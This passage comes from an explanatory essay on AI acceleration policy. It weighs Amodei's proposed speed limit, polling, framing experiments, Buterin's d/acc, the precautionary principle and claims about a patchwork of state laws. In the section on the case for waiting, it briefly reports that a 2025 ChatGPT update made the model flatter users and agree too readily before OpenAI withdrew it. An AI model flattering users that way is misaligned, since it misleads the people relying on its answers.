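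In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for an immediate slowdown in the progress of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the call.

Amodei still accepts much of the accelerationists' case. The essay opens with a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and warns that refusing to build AI might leave it to authoritarian powers. Amodei had accepted both points for years while building AI quickly. Amodei's conclusion changed because of a new estimate of the danger, so events seem to have influenced it more than anyone's choice of words did.

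In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in November. The headings in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) outline them: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under the speed limit a company with a much stronger new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. If a new generation now takes six months, this would stretch the cycle to eight or nine months, and a company would produce about four generations in three years instead of six.

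So far this is a proposal. Sacks called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). Amodei's September essay had already drawn doubts from the opposite side. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomes the admission that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks why the industry should police itself. Karpf also notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company that is ahead can gain from rules that keep every company in its current position. Still, the chief executives' support for a slowdown hurts accelerationists, because they can no longer say that only outsiders want one.

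### Public opinion in America and elsewhere

In October 2026, AP-NORC reported in "Most adults think AI is developing too fast" that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties. Only 8 per cent said AI was developing too slowly. The question didn't mention China, medicine or any other possible trade-off, so it measures unease more than support for a particular law.

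The wording of a single question can mislead, so Our World in Data's "No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI" (November 2026) compared five surveys that asked about AI in different ways. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. In one, a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that AI could one day threaten human survival.

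Americans' worry about AI is older than the accelerationists' campaign. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in August 2023, two months before Andreessen published his manifesto. It was 50 per cent in 2025, so opinion had hardly moved after two years of manifestos, podcasts and presidential speeches in favour of speed. A national average can't show whether the arguments failed or whether they worked and warnings from the other side cancelled them out.

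AI executives may have added to the public's fear of AI. Persily thinks their public warnings about lost jobs and other dangers reinforced an older distrust of technology companies. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard from voters who felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, but who weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. If Mamo is right, telling such people that AI is unstoppable would probably make that feeling worse. These are the impressions of two experienced observers, and nobody has measured how much the executives' words contributed to the fear.

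Opinion elsewhere is often more favorable. "Global Attitudes on AI 2026" (Ipsos, 2026) surveyed 32 countries and found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Part of the gap may come from the samples, since online surveys in poorer countries tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than average. There is little reason to credit accelerationists with the excitement, since their best-known writers are American and address Americans. People who have seen new technology arrive along with rising incomes may expect the same from AI.

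### What experiments can tell

In a 2025 study, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether messages about AI change people's minds. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, randomly assigning people to different messages and comparing their answers. Some people read headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others read about harms it was already causing, such as bias, or about its benefits.

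Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned every group much more. This is evidence against a common complaint about the cautious side, that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems such as biased algorithms. The result also shows that a few headlines can shift survey answers, but not how long the shift lasts or whether it changes votes. A headline about benefits is also a much weaker stimulus than one of Altman's essays.

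In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested the argument from national rivalry in a survey experiment with 2,000 American adults. They gave some participants one of three short messages, saying that the United States should stay ahead of China, that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, or that humanity shared a common interest. They then asked about investing in military AI and cooperating with China. The messages did little to change people's preferences. The survey took place four years before ChatGPT, when few people had thought about AI, and its questions concerned weapons, so a similar test today might come out differently.

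Experiments also tend to exaggerate the effect of a framing, because participants usually see only one. In 2004 the political scientist James Druckman tested problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, in which people choose differently depending on whether outcomes are described as lives saved or as deaths. The effect shrank greatly, and often vanished, when participants also saw the opposite framing or discussed the problem with people who had seen it. People who follow the argument about AI regularly hear both sides, which may partly explain why years of campaigning have moved the polls so little.

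People who work with AI use framings for more than persuasion. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) combined a computer analysis of newspaper articles and tweets with 57 interviews of people who work with AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found that interviewees used framings to keep up with the large volume of news, explain AI to colleagues and family, decide who was responsible for its effects, and weigh one goal against another. Whether to speed up or slow down AI development was one of the three main debates with competing framings.

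This helps explain why a phrase like "the race with China" is useful even to people it doesn't convince. It gives a busy manager a quick way to talk about a trade-off. Anthis and colleagues also warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people fall back on a familiar framing. They interviewed only 44 people, 13 of them twice, all English speakers found through LinkedIn events. The study describes how such people think and talk, but wasn't designed to measure whether any framing changed their minds.

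A better test of accelerationist rhetoric would give people a passage from Andreessen, a passage from Amodei, or both, and ask them about a specific bill that day and again a month later. It could also include a plain version of each argument, without images such as sharks, murder or a race, to show how much the imagery affects people's answers.

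## What risks do these framings pose for policy, and how do their defenders reply?

Framings can harm policy even if they persuade few voters, because legislators and officials also use them to decide which options to consider. Accelerationists tend to present AI policy as a choice between moving and standing still, and to ask people who want limits to prove their case first. They trust markets to find the right direction and often treat the outcome as inevitable. These positions have respectable arguments behind them, but they can also lead a government to overlook important issues.

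### Speed up which technologies?

Verdon's "accelerate or die" and Andreessen's comparison of societies to sharks, which must grow or die, both treat technology as if it had a single speed. But a government can fund vaccine research while restricting who may order the DNA of a dangerous virus, and neither "fast" nor "slow" describes that policy well.

Six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, Buterin (2023), in *My techno-optimism*, agreed that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade of delay would be very harmful. He argued that direction matters as well as speed, and that the pursuit of profit alone won't lead to the best direction. Solar panels, for example, became cheap after decades of worry about the climate led engineers to work on them and governments to fund the research.

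Buterin calls his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, such as air filters, rapid vaccines, secure software and tools for checking claims online. He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, as in Switzerland, whose mountains helped it survive with little central power. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) argues that defence, decentralisation and acceleration are all needed. Without defence, the world stays dangerous until somebody takes it over as its protector. Without decentralisation, that protector may itself be dangerous. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of progress, and whoever cheats gets ahead.

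Defensive technologies are often hard to sell. Suppose each person with a virus infects three others. If air filtering halves that number to 1.5 and masks cut it by another 40 per cent, to 0.9, the outbreak dies out. Everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing, so companies will supply too little filtering. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admires Buterin's essay but observes that it doesn't specify how markets would have to change.

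Buterin has since put more emphasis on new ways to fund such goods. One is quadratic funding, in which a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … )²

where each c is one person's contribution and a central fund makes up the difference. A hundred people who give $1 each would raise $10,000, while one person who gives $100 would raise only $100. (In practice the fund is limited, so organisers scale the amounts down.) The formula rewards wide support, but Buterin concedes that it tends to become a popularity contest, in which essential work that nobody sees gets nothing.

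It can also be hard to tell which technologies are defensive. An AI system that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or help a thief break in. Buterin accepts that such labels are unclear in some cases, but says the same is true of "freedom", which is still a useful idea. That is a fair answer for air filters, but a weaker one for general-purpose AI, the technology at the centre of this debate, because the same model can be used for both defence and attack.

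*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* doubts that a culture of building only the right things could survive for generations if incentives worked against it. Buterin finds a different objection most compelling, which is that there may not be time to build the defences if superintelligence is only a few years away, so somebody also has to slow down the dangerous work. He would begin with legal liability. If that weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week, which would cover every chip or none so that no army could exempt itself.

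This design is meant to avoid centralizing power, but it would give each of the three bodies a great deal of it, since any one of them could halt the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. Buterin calls both measures temporary because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

Accelerationists can reply that nobody knows in advance which inventions will protect people. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and scientists now use them to design medicines. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and Verdon debated whether anyone can steer AI. Useful inventions are hard to predict, which is a good reason to distrust a detailed official list of approved technologies. But governments already influence the direction of research through grants, patents and military spending, so they would still be steering it even if they declared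 themselves in favour of speed.

### Who has to prove what?

Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues for "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to build new things without asking first. In the institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he predicts that a precautionary approach would mean fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (Technology Liberation Front, 2022) compares the precautionary principle to a red light and permissionless innovation to a green light, with many mixtures in between.

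Bobbert's (2025) *Environmental damage, climate change and the precautionary principle from an ethical perspective* shows that people use the phrase "precautionary principle" for rules of very different strength. Under the version that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A European Parliament summary goes further, saying that a possibly harmful action shouldn't go ahead until there is more evidence. The strictest version makes the innovator prove that no harm will follow. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Groundwater Protection in Selected Countries* admits that this is a negative proof and "therefore not possible".

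Thierer and Andreessen are right to reject the strictest version of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that it would also forbid most regulation, since regulation can cause harm too. A ban on AI in hospitals, for instance, might lead to deaths, and nobody could prove that it wouldn't. But a government could follow the Rio version and still allow every AI product on the market, if it also took affordable precautions, such as requiring companies to report accidents.

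Thierer's rule also has an exception. According to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he thinks experiments should proceed unless a technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", while targeted laws deal with particular abuses. Moderates on both sides therefore accept that governments may sometimes act before they are certain, but disagree about how much evidence governments need.

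A simple calculation helps to show what that should depend on. Suppose that releasing an AI system brings a benefit B if it is safe and does harm H if it is not, and that p is the probability that it is unsafe. Release is better on average than holding the system back if

p < B / (B + H)

If the benefit and the harm are equally large, release makes sense as long as the system is less than 50 per cent likely to be unsafe. If the harm would be 99 times as large, the limit is 1 per cent. A company that can switch off a faulty product within a day keeps the harm small, and Thierer's approach suits that case well. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so the estimate of harm has to include any damage they later do with it.

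An AI company knows far more about its unreleased model than a legislator does. It is therefore reasonable to ask the company to test the model and publish the results, which is a much lighter burden than proving that nothing can go wrong.

Both ways of assigning the burden can produce biased decisions. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* observes that the costs of prevention are usually visible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are vague and come later. Governments took about half a century to act on the first credible warning about asbestos, made in 1898, and then acted only gradually. But people who would have benefited from a delayed invention rarely know it, so they don't complain. Winter and Bullock also argue in *Radical Optionality* that the precautionary principle offers little guidance on what to regulate, because it starts from ignorance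 of the risks.

### The nuclear example

Andreessen claims in his manifesto that the precautionary principle was invented to stop countries from building nuclear power stations on a large scale. This gets the history wrong. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces it to German clean-air laws of the 1960s and 1970s. Cousy (1996), in *The Precautionary Principle*, writes that the West German government treated it as a basic principle in its first environmental programme, in 1971. That government was building nuclear power stations at the time.

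*Vorsorge* does appear in German nuclear law, but as a condition for building reactors rather than a ban on them. Officials could license a plant only if its builders had taken the precautions that current science and technology required. The precautionary principle didn't appear in English-language documents until 1982, and by then American utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors.

Andreessen has stronger evidence for his claim that abandoning nuclear power was a mistake. Coal has killed hundreds of times as many people per unit of electricity as nuclear power, even including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, mostly through air pollution from coal. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that Germany's decision to close reactors was causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year, because coal plants replaced much of the lost power.

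Caution was only one reason nuclear power stalled, however. New safety rules did raise costs, especially when regulators changed them halfway through construction. But American utilities began cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly and borrowing had become expensive. American builders also kept changing their reactor designs, whereas France built the same few designs repeatedly and came to get most of its electricity from those reactors.

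The economist John Quiggin thinks Andreessen is optimistic about the wrong technology. Quiggin (2023) notes that new nuclear reactors have barely kept pace with closures, while the world was adding about 400 gigawatts of solar panels a year, almost as much as the capacity of all its reactors. Comparing capacity overstates solar's output, because panels produce nothing at night. A year's new panels would generate roughly a fifth as much electricity as the reactors do. That is still a remarkable amount to add in one year, and government subsidies helped start the boom.

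Germany judged the danger of reactors without giving enough weight to the danger of what would replace them, and policymakers could make the same mistake with AI. Anyone who wants to keep driverless cars off the road should compare them with human drivers, who kill more than a million people a year. But for the most powerful general-purpose models, the alternative to this year's model is usually last year's, which already does a great deal. The loss from a short delay is the difference between the two models, which is unlikely to be as large as the difference between a reactor and a coal plant.

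### Who pays when markets steer?

Competing companies are good at finding out what customers want, but they often miss harm to other people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* applies this point to the environment. When a machine becomes more efficient, people tend to use it more, which economists call the rebound effect. If new chips halve the electricity that each AI answer needs and people then ask for three times as many answers, electricity use rises by half.

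The paper proposes limits on the energy that data centres use, or taxes that make companies pay for the damage they cause. Both are compatible with an ordinary market economy, because a limit lets the price of energy vary and a tax lets the amount used vary. The paper also calls for non-profit AI laboratories and an end to growth as the goal of rich countries, partly because AI developed in an economy devoted to growth would, it argues, learn to pursue endless growth itself. It offers no evidence for this claim. A model's behaviour depends on its data and on what its developers reward, and they don't reward it for increasing GDP.

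In a speech published in June 2026, the Chinese scholar Lu Zhoulai makes the broader criticism that American accelerationists hope to rescue capitalism from stagnation but are speeding up monopoly and inequality instead. Railways and electricity took decades to spread, which gave societies time to adapt their institutions. With AI, a few companies on the American west coast gained control of the models, chips and data within years. Other businesses must rent from them, and Lu thinks the result will be "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary people.

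Lu's point about time is good, and suggests that even a beneficial technology can arrive too fast. Some of his other claims are weaker. He says that each new AI job in America destroys dozens of traditional ones, but cites no study. He also says that an American executive order on AI removed the legal obstacles to acceleration, although such an order can't override state laws.

Lu prefers China's system, in which the state directs development and has more tools besides the market. But state direction can overlook bystanders too. Buterin recalls that when he visited China in 2014, smog was thought to be shortening lives by more than five years. The air was much cleaner by 2020, which shows that a government can repair such damage once it decides to. But people harmed in the meantime need a way to press it to act, and censorship makes that harder.

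Defenders of markets can point to existing law, which is a better answer than trusting companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that the law already protects third parties because courts can punish fraud and make people pay for injuries, whatever technology they used. "Fraud is still fraud," Dickinson writes. This protection works well when victims can tell who harmed them and the damage is large enough to be worth a lawsuit, but badly when a million people lose $20 each or when the damage exceeds what the company owns. Compulsory insurance would help with very large damage, since an insurer would want to inspect the system before covering it.

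Buterin also favours liability, because it adapts to new technology better than detailed rules do. He would extend it to the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a disaster. That would encourage everyone to improve their security, but it could also make a hospital pay for damage done through its computers after somebody else broke into them.

### If it is inevitable, who decides?

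When officials or executives describe rapid AI development as inevitable, they leave voters to decide only how to adapt. Nielsen says that anyone who justifies building advanced AI by asking what would happen "if China did it first" has already given up much of their power to choose. He also thinks people are quite good at abandoning dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones, citing asbestos and DDT.

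Voters can even reject a technology that is ready to use, though they are not necessarily right to do so. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5 per cent to 49.5 not to open a completed nuclear power station. A coal-fired plant later went up nearby.

Accelerationists can answer that more than a billion people choose to use AI, and that Trump won an election after promising to repeal Biden's AI rules. Neither fact quite shows consent to the fastest possible development, because using a chatbot to write letters doesn't mean agreeing to superintelligence, and few people voted in 2024 mainly on AI. A stronger reply is that no single country can settle the matter, because AI developed elsewhere will affect its citizens anyway. This limits what a national vote can achieve, but a country still has plenty to decide, including who is liable for accidents, where data centres go and what its government should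 seek in negotiations.

*The economic alignment problem* suggests citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people study a question and make recommendations. Ireland used one, with members chosen largely at random, before its 2018 referendum on abortion. An assembly on AI could ask its members to weigh medical benefits against the risk of disaster, which opinion polls seldom do. But its organisers would choose the experts, and the technology might change considerably before the assembly reported. Not every decision should go to a majority, either, since most people would object if their neighbours could vote on which software they were allowed to write.

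### The case for waiting

Dickinson argues that new technologies tend to inspire wonder, then fear, then legislation. In his view, lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and their guesses can lock in the first designs. Large companies help write the rules and can afford to follow them. Changing a rule is then so slow and legally risky for agencies that the rule stays in force after the technology has changed.

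Buterin thinks California's SB 1047 was "overfitted" to the AI of its time. Its definition of a powerful model relied on a training cost of more than $100 million, and he points out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained an excellent model for about $6 million. That figure covers the final training run, not the research behind it. Buterin disagrees with the many critics who claimed the bill threatened open-source AI.

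Forecasters struggle even with technologies simpler than AI. Winter and Bullock note that for more than a decade, forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, but it continued at about 25 per cent a year. At that rate, an industry grows more than ninefold in ten years. If experts could be so wrong about solar power, legislators are unlikely to foresee how people will use AI.

Wide use also reveals faults that tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests had looked good, but users noticed the problem at once, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. This is how permissionless innovation should work, but it requires that people can see the fault and the company can undo it. The example is therefore less reassuring about a system whose faults are hidden or that can't be withdrawn.

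Defenders also worry about who would hold the power to control AI. Buterin complains that many plans to save the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules, although he thinks armies are the most likely to cause a catastrophe. In his informal online polls, a large majority preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to leaving it to a monopoly, whoever the monopolist was. His followers aren't typical of the public, but their answers suggest that people can want caution without wanting central control.

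These are better reasons to write rules carefully than to write none. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma: while a technology is young, people don't know enough to control it well, and by the time they do, it is too widespread to change easily. Leaded petrol and asbestos became entrenched in this way without any early law to protect them. Legislators can reduce both dangers by starting with duties to report and test, which produce knowledge, and by making detailed rules expire on a set date unless renewed. Dickinson himself accepts changes to the law in response to technology, as long as they are rare, modest and general.

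### The same risks on the cautious side

People who fear AI can also frame the debate in ways that hide policy choices. "Stop or die" is as crude as "accelerate or die" if people apply it equally to a program that reads X-rays and an attempt to build superintelligence. Campaigners who demand proof that an AI system could never cause a catastrophe are asking for the impossible, as are people who apply the strictest version of the precautionary principle. Campaigners can also overlook third parties, such as patients in poor countries who might benefit from AI but have no vote in the countries deciding on a pause.

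Talk of emergency can take decisions away from the public as effectively as talk of inevitability. If extinction seems close, secrecy and surveillance may seem acceptable. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Bostrom imagined everyone wearing a "freedom tag" that constantly sent video and sound for machines to analyse. He wasn't recommending it, but it shows how far the reasoning can go. Caution has a real advantage, since most pauses are easier to undo than a catastrophe, but a government that had built such a surveillance system might be very reluctant to take it down.

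Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* argues that both camps distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and poorly paid work behind the scenes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of such distraction among people who read headlines. Legislators could still be distracted, because they have time to pass only a few laws.

### Testing a claim: would a patchwork of state laws cripple AI?

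Opponents of state AI laws often say that a patchwork of rules would cripple the American AI industry. Readers can test this claim by asking what it means, what evidence supports it, which alternatives it omits, who would be harmed if it were wrong, and what would change the speaker's mind.

"Patchwork" can mean that states have many laws, that the laws differ, or that they conflict. If one state requires a safety report and another requires a longer one, a company can write the longer one and send it to both. Obeying both states would be impossible only if one required what the other prohibited. "Cripple" is also a much stronger claim than "cost money".

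ECAEF's *How America risks regulating itself* cites as evidence the more than 600 AI bills that state legislatures saw in 2024 and the hundreds more in early 2025. But only about a hundred of the 2024 bills became law, and many of those dealt with narrow subjects such as faked videos of candidates. Dickinson offers a better example, a Mississippi law that makes social media companies check their users' ages. Bluesky, a small rival to X, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it didn't have the means to comply. This is good evidence that a state law can drive small companies out. But one law was enough to do it, and the same requirement in a national law would have affected them everywhere.

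Differing state rules could still impose serious costs on smaller companies. If each of the 50 states required its own report at $20,000 apiece, the total of $1 million would take a tenth of the revenue of a company that earns $10 million a year. The same fixed cost would hardly affect the leading laboratories. California's SB 53 has applied to them since January 2026, and they have since released their most capable models so far. SB 53 is a light law, so this doesn't show that a strict one would be harmless. Every state has also had its own data breach reporting law since 2018, and the software industry has kept growing.

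Calling state AI laws a "patchwork" suggests that the only alternative is for Congress to block them. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further, or replace state laws with an equally strict federal law. States could adopt a common text, as they did with much of commercial law, or accept one another's reports. They could also exempt small companies, as SB 53 does from its strictest duties. Any of these would reduce the cost of differing rules without leaving AI unregulated.

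If Congress blocked state laws and the claim turned out to be wrong, people harmed by AI would bear the harm. A job applicant rejected by a faulty program, for instance, might lose a right to challenge the decision. If the claim is right and Congress does nothing, small companies and their customers will be worse off, and the largest companies may gain from having fewer rivals.

People who claim that strict state laws hold back small AI companies should be able to say what evidence would count against that claim. They might agree to drop it if, after three years, small AI companies in states with strict laws were spending less than 1 per cent of their revenue on compliance and growing as fast as similar companies elsewhere. Supporters of state laws should do the same. For example, they could agree to back a single national standard if a tenth of small AI companies had withdrawn products from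 at least one state because its rules differed from those of other states.
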